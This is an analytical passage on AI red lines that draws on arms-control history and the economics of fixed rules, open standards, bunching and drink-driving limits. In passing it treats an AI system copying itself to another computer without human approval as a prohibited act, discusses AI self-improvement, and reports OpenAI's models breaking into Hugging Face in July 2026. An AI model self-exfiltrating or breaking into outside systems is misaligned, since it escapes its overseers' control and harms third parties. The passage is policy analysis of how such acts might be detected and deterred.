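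Limits on uses and behaviours are less arbitrary than limits on a capability score, but they can still depend on an unstated continuous quantity. If an officer approves every target an AI suggests and spends two seconds on each, it is debatable whether a human is in control. The participants saw that it was hard to tell real review from rubber-stamping.

A developer may also cross a limit on behaviour by accident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no government or company had ordered the attack. A threat can make developers more careful, but it cannot deter a breach that nobody decided to commit. A government would also be punishing another country for a company's mistake, which is harder to justify to allies than a response to a deliberate breach.

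Capability limits apply before anyone does harm, but capabilities are harder to measure. One suggestion from London was to use uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task alone, people do it with AI, and AI does it by itself. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed alone and 18 percent succeed with AI, in groups of 50. The gain is 8 points, but the margin of error is about 13.5 points either way, so the AI might have made no difference. Ruling that out with 95 percent confidence would take more than 140 people in each group, and governments would still have to decide whether an 8-point gain was too large.

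Some participants wanted an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights while in use. A limit of zero is salient, but the ban would not cover all self-improvement, because an AI with fixed weights can still help design its successor. Others noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit is contentious.

For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several participants preferred to extend existing treaties to AI through court rulings and expected a new treaty to be weaker. One advantage of this approach is that governments have already accepted the underlying prohibition. For most other risks, participants favoured gradual steps such as procurement rules, model laws and independent testing before release. Many thought red lines would stay symbolic unless outsiders could verify compliance.

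### Candidate triggers compared

The table shows how the four weaknesses apply to one trigger of each main type. Its example of a prohibited act is an AI system copying itself to another computer without human approval.

| Trigger | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre's power | Yes, no number of megawatts stands out | Only slightly | No for the building, yes for what its chips are doing | Yes, a developer can use smaller sites or train for longer |
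| Operations in a training run | Yes, apart from the pull of powers of ten | Somewhat, since states must agree on what to count | Largely, without access to the developer's records | Yes, it misses later improvements and needs revising as methods improve |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Yes, except at 100 percent | Very, since nobody has an agreed unit | Yes, the work happens inside companies | Partly, since people can also make fast progress |
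| A prohibited act | No | Somewhat, since "approval" can be vague | Often, unless the copy causes visible trouble | Yes, a dangerous system may never commit the act |

Power is the easiest to observe, but it is a loose proxy. At 1.4 kilowatts for each Nvidia H100 chip, including its share of servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 chips and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in six weeks. A 50-megawatt site would take twelve weeks. A developer could therefore stay under a 100-megawatt limit by using the smaller site and training for six weeks longer. The share of research done by AI is much closer to what MAIM's supporters fear, but it is much harder to observe.

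Governments could use a visible quantity to decide what to inspect and reserve punishment for conduct more closely tied to the danger. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed inspections of tests above 35 kilotons while the limit stayed at 150. Inspectors could similarly visit data centres above a certain size, and the choice of size would matter less because exceeding it would lead to an inspection rather than an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja list data centre inspections among their proposals, so supporters of deterrence and of prohibition might both accept this.

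The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The Athens participants had said that any universal limit on self-improvement would first require these two governments to coordinate, and they doubted that the political climate would allow it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such talks to make vague limits clearer. Talks could also get around the circularity that Abecassis describes if each government opened some of its facilities in exchange for access to the other's, rather than under threat.

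A modest first step could be an AI equivalent of the joint nuclear tests of 1988, which helped settle a long argument about instruments. Testers from both countries would examine the same models and compare their results, so they would know how far their measurements differ before either government relied on those measurements to accuse the other.

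## Fixed rules, open standards and ways to divide a continuous scale

Governments have little practice in setting limits on one another's AI projects, but they routinely set limits on their own citizens. Many of these limits are on continuous quantities, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol, a household's income, or a firm's payroll. Officials apply some of them thousands of times a year, so researchers can measure how people behave near the limit.

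Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the limit in advance, from a standard, which leaves the judgment for later. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Netanyahu's line at one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent was a rule, while the American warning to Iran not to get "too close for comfort" was a standard.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what it requires and a judge must then decide whether they guessed correctly. The choice therefore depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose a numerical rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 10 to apply, while a standard costs 100,000 to write and 500 to apply. The rule becomes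 cheaper overall after about 1,840 cases, which a busy road may produce in a month.

A red line may come into play only once or twice, so this arithmetic seems to favour a standard. Kaplow's other point favours a rule, because people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is, and a standard's content is decided only after they have acted. The purpose of a red line is to influence a government before it acts. A declarer that chooses a standard avoids having to pick a number, but its opponent then has to guess where the line is, and will probably guess in its own favour.

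The usual complaint about rules is that they catch the wrong cases. A limit of 50 km/h catches a careful driver on an empty road and misses a reckless one in fog. Kaplow pointed out that such errors depend on how detailed a law is, which is a separate question from whether officials give it content before or after people act. A rule can be elaborate, like the American chip controls of 2023, and a standard can be crude. More detail reduces the errors but makes a law harder to write and follow.

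### Too much caution or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that uncertainty about where a limit lies can skew people's behavior in either direction, even when a court's errors are unbiased. They wrote this paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, for the US Federal Trade Commission the year before their better-known article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

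Imagine a factory that gains B(x) from emitting x tonnes of smoke, which does harm L(x) to its neighbours. The law forbids "unreasonable" smoke. If F(x) is the chance that a court finds x tonnes unreasonable and fines the factory for the full harm, the factory expects to gain

P(x) = B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

Suppose the factory gains B(x) = 20x − x² from emitting x tonnes, and each tonne does 10 of harm. The gain minus the harm is largest at 5 tonnes, and the factory would emit exactly 5 if the law set a clear limit there. The table shows two kinds of doubt. In the first, the court is equally likely to put the limit at 4, 5 or 6 tonnes. In the second, there are few inspectors and the courts are erratic, so the chance of a fine starts low and rises by only 5 percentage points with each tonne.

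| Tonnes | Gain | Fine if liable | Chance of fine, narrow doubt | Expected gain | Chance of fine, weak enforcement | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 40 | 0% | **64** | 10% | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 50 | 33% | 58 | 15% | 67.5 |
| 6 | 84 | 60 | 67% | 44 | 20% | 72 |
| 7 | 91 | 70 | 100% | 21 | 25% | **73.5** |
| 8 | 96 | 80 | 100% | 16 | 30% | 72 |

Under narrow doubt the factory stops at 4 tonnes, which is too cautious, because the fifth tonne is worth 11 and brings a one-in-three chance of a fine of 50. Under weak enforcement it goes on to 7. In general, it will be too cautious if, at the best level of x,

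F′(x) × L(x) > (1 − F(x)) × L′(x)

where F′ is how much one more unit raises the chance of punishment and L′ is the harm that unit does. The left side is the reward for making punishment less likely. The right side is the part of the extra harm that the factory expects to get away with. At 5 tonnes under weak enforcement, the left side is 2.5 and the right side 8.5.

A vague red line on a smooth scale usually resembles the weak-enforcement case, because one more small step hardly changes the chance of punishment. Vagueness encourages caution only if the other side believes each step makes punishment noticeably more likely, and salami tactics consist largely of choosing steps that don't noticeably raise that chance.

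The size of the penalty at the limit also matters. If the court fines the factory only for the harm above the limit, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and the factory emits 6 tonnes instead of 4 even when its doubt about the limit covers only a narrow range. Graduated penalties that start near zero therefore work badly when the limit is vague.

Economists often recommend dividing a penalty by the chance of imposing it. Under weak enforcement, the chance at 5 tonnes is 15 percent, so the fine would be nearly seven times the harm and the factory would cut its smoke to 3 tonnes. With a multiplier of 2.5, it would stop at 5 tonnes. Calfee and Craswell's explanation is that larger violations are also more likely to draw a fine, which gives the factory a second reason to hold back.

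Uncertainty can harm those who are trying to comply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarises research by Baker and Raskolnikov, which found that greater legal uncertainty harms firms when larger deviations are more likely to bring enforcement. Governments also respond more readily to large violations, so the other side benefits less from complying with a vague red line, which weakens the assurance. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that lower uncertainty tends to increase compliance, but that legal advice tends to erode it over time. A regulator can counter this erosion by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous. A government that tests a vague red line in small steps learns much the same things as a firm does from legal advice.

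### Crowding just below the number

A clear number avoids these problems but creates another, which economists call bunching. In France, a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report details of its staff to the labour ministry, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50, and unusually few were in a range above the threshold, while American firms showed no such bulge.

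Firm sizes normally follow a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line has a bulge just below 50 workers, then a gap, and then continues at a lower level. From that drop, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their model a firm that crosses the threshold pays this on all its workers, so hiring the fiftieth costs about as much as hiring 2.15 people. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely. These totals depend on the model far more than the bulge does, because the bulge is visible in the raw counts.

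Some firms also avoid the threshold by giving workers longer hours, buying more machinery or splitting into several legal entities, each with fewer than 50 employees, according to *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017). Splitting is the French equivalent of linking smaller data centres to stay under a power limit. The economists warned that their results do not show the duties to be excessive, because the study measured only the costs.

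Taxpayers bunch as well, but how much depends on what happens at the threshold. Emmanuel Saez (2010) studied points in the American tax system where the rate changes only on income above that point, so going slightly over costs little. He found clear bunching at the first such point in a tax credit for low earners, almost entirely among the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied thresholds in Pakistan at which the rate on a person's entire income jumped. If the rate rises from 5 to 6 percent at an income of 400,000 rupees, earning one more rupee adds about 4,000 rupees in tax. They found large, sharp bunching below these thresholds. Yet most people just above them stayed there, even though they would have kept more money by earning a little less.

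Bunching just under a limit is evidence that people believe in the limit, since firms would not stay at 49 employees to avoid a law they expected officials to ignore. Whether the limit has failed depends on what lies just under it. A workplace with 49 people is hardly different from one with 50, and the only loss is a few works councils. But a large stock of uranium enriched to just under 90 percent is nearly as dangerous as the material the limit forbids.

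### Why an arbitrary number works for drink-driving

American states once relied on police officers' judgment to decide who was too drunk to drive. The breathalyser, invented in 1956, gave them a cheap way to measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, and many states replaced that open standard with a fixed rule. The first limits were generous, at 0.15 percent. States lowered them to 0.10 in the 1980s and to 0.08 around 2000. The limit has kept its force through these changes, even though nothing distinctive happens to a driver at 0.08.

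Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied breath tests in Washington State, where a reading of 0.08 is an offence and one above 0.15 is an aggravated offence. For a first conviction, the aggravated offence raises the minimum jail term from 24 to 48 hours and the loss of the licence from 90 days to a year. Drivers just below each limit are probably much like those just above it, so a sudden difference in their later behaviour is likely to come from the punishment. Hansen compared 95,111 tests around the lower limit and 146,626 around the higher one. Drivers just over 0.08 were about 2 percentage points (17 percent) less likely to be tested again, or to refuse a test, within four years. Those just over 0.15 were a further percentage point (9 percent) less likely.

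These drivers had already had contact with the police, so the study measures how punishment affects people who have experienced it, not how many others drink less because they know about the limit. Earlier research that Hansen cites comes closer to measuring that wider effect, and found that lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 cut traffic deaths by up to 7.2 percent. Hansen thinks deterrence explains most of his results but cannot rule out some effect from suspended licences or treatment.

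Blood alcohol readings did not cluster just below 0.08 or 0.15. A driver cannot aim at 0.079, because the level depends on what he has eaten, how fast he drank and how his body processes alcohol. Limits on states and companies lack this advantage, since Iran measured its own uranium stock and Nvidia knew the exact score of every chip it designed.

A limit that works may still be set in the wrong place. When American safety officials proposed lowering the blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05, Hansen expected the change to save relatively few lives. The University of Oregon's *UO economist* quotes his figure of about 800 deaths a year in crashes involving drivers between 0.05 and 0.08, while most fatal accidents involved drivers between 0.13 and 0.24. He preferred penalties that keep rising with blood alcohol.

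### The margin that police add

Washington state gives drivers the benefit of some measurement error. Each driver blows twice, and only the lower reading counts. If the errors in the two readings were independent and equally likely to be high or low, a driver exactly at the 0.08 limit would test over it both times only one time in four. The two readings usually differ by a few thousandths at most, so the margin is small.

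Speed limits have a larger margin. Police guidance in Britain suggests acting from 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour above the limit, which is 35 in a 30 zone and 79 on a motorway with a limit of 70. Speedometers have errors too. European rules forbid them to show less than the true speed but let them show up to 10 percent plus 4 km/h more, so a driver whose dial shows 35 miles an hour may be travelling at anything from about 30 to 35.

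It is hard to tell whether drivers treat 35 as the real limit. In free-flowing traffic on British roads with a 30 limit, official counts have found roughly half of cars above it, but few by more than 10 miles an hour. Drivers who rely on the margin would behave like this, and so would drivers who have never heard of it and feel comfortable at 33. A proper test would change the margin on some roads, tell drivers about the change, and keep the signs the same.

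A legislator who expects drivers to use the whole margin can post a limit of 30 to get them to drive at 35. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests that lowering the limit by 5 would slow traffic, but by less than 5, at least when fines cover only the excess. Drivers can also come to regard the sign as a formality, which is a more serious problem for a government that wants its opponent to take a number literally.

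### Six ways to put a step on a smooth scale

Legislators, treaty negotiators and engineers have found several ways to make one point on a scale matter more than the points around it. Each mainly corrects one or two of the four weaknesses of red lines.

| Technique | Main weakness repaired | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a natural break, such as zero or a first nuclear test | Arbitrary | Both sides recognise it without argument | The break may come too early to be acceptable or too late to help |
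| Tie the line to a discrete act, such as expelling inspectors | Arbitrary, unverifiable | The violation is public and has a date | The danger can grow without the act |
| Set a warning level below the enforcement level | Unverifiable | Time to check and to organise a response | The other side may treat everything up to the second level as allowed |
| Make the number a rebuttable presumption | Arbitrary | Harmless cases can escape | Somebody has to judge the excuses |
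| Combine several measures | Incomplete | Fewer ways around the limit | More false alarms, or more loopholes |
| Publish the margin of error | Imprecise, unverifiable | Fewer disputes over slight excesses | The margin may become part of the limit |

Refusing a breath test is a discrete act, and in most American states it carries the same punishment as failing one. Otherwise the drunkest drivers would all refuse, and even under this rule about one in six drivers asked to take the test in Washington refused. Similarly, a red line on a nuclear programme can treat expelling inspectors as equivalent to enriching to 90 percent, so that the declarer does not have to prove what is happening inside a plant. But a state can also restrict access gradually, as Iran did in 2022 when it removed some cameras but still admitted inspectors. The declarer should therefore name the particular seals, cameras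 or visits whose loss would count as crossing the line. It should also say what happens if its own bombs drive the inspectors out, as happened in Iran in 2025.

For a warning level, the gap between the two numbers has to be wide enough to be useful. If the quantity grows by r a month, the declarer needs t months to respond, and a measurement may be wrong by e, then the gap should be at least

r × t + e

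If a uranium stock grows by 8 kilograms a month, inspectors' estimates may be off by 10 kilograms, and governments take three months to agree on a response, the warning level needs to be 34 kilograms below the red line. Doubling the number of centrifuges raises that gap to 58 kilograms, so the warning level has to come down as the programme grows. The 35-kiloton inspection level for nuclear tests worked well partly because it triggered only a visit by inspectors. A warning level that triggers only a speech is likely to lose its effect after two or three uses.

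A presumption treats anything above the threshold as dangerous unless its owner shows otherwise, as in the EU's law on AI models. It suits a quantity that is only a proxy, because crossing the threshold requires the owner to produce evidence but does not settle the matter. Someone still has to judge that evidence. Hans Blix could do so for Iraq's missiles, with help from a panel of experts, but a state that declares a unilateral red line would be judging evidence from its own adversary.

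A rule that combines several tests must either require all of them to show a violation or accept any one, as the American chip rules showed. If each of two independent tests catches 80 percent of real violations, requiring both catches only 64 percent, while accepting either catches 96 percent. Accepting any one test also produces more false alarms. Three independent tests that each wrongly accuse 5 percent of innocent parties will together accuse about 14 percent. That rate is tolerable when the response is a request for paperwork, but when it is an air strike, the declarer will want the tests to agree and will have to accept that some violators get through.

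Publishing the margin of error would have helped in the dispute over Soviet tests, because the treaty never defined a "slight" breach. If both governments know that readings up to 185 kilotons don't prove a breach, a reading of 170 need not cause a crisis. A published margin risks giving the other side a higher limit to aim at, but the declarer can offset this by setting a lower limit, so that the limit plus the margin still falls short of the danger. Keeping the margin secret would avoid this risk only until the opponent discovered the margin by testing, and the two sides would not have agreed to it.

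All six make it easier to agree that a violation has happened, which helps only a declarer that is willing to respond. None of them reduces what the declarer would lose by carrying out its threat.

### Where the comparison with law fails

Officials lose nothing by punishing a motorist caught with a blood alcohol level of 0.081, and they would have to explain themselves if they let him go. He cannot retaliate against the police or appeal to a friendly government. In the enforcement condition, K is tiny, so it hardly matters that d is small. When a state crosses a line, its opponent has to decide whether that particular violation is worth punishing, when doing so may lead to war.

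Courts also learn from handling many small violations. Washington could set a limit, watch hundreds of thousands of tests and adjust the penalties. A red line may be tested only once, by an opponent whose choices affect its own survival. Researchers cannot look for bunching among countries as economists did among French firms, because one country that stops just below a limit may be obeying it or may not have wanted to go further.

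The exceptions are limits that a state has accepted and that an outside body measures every day, as the IAEA did in Iran after 2015. These limits work like traffic law until a violation has to be punished. A breathalyser reading goes to a court that took no part in the arrest, but when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the council's members included the United States, which had bombed the plants in question.
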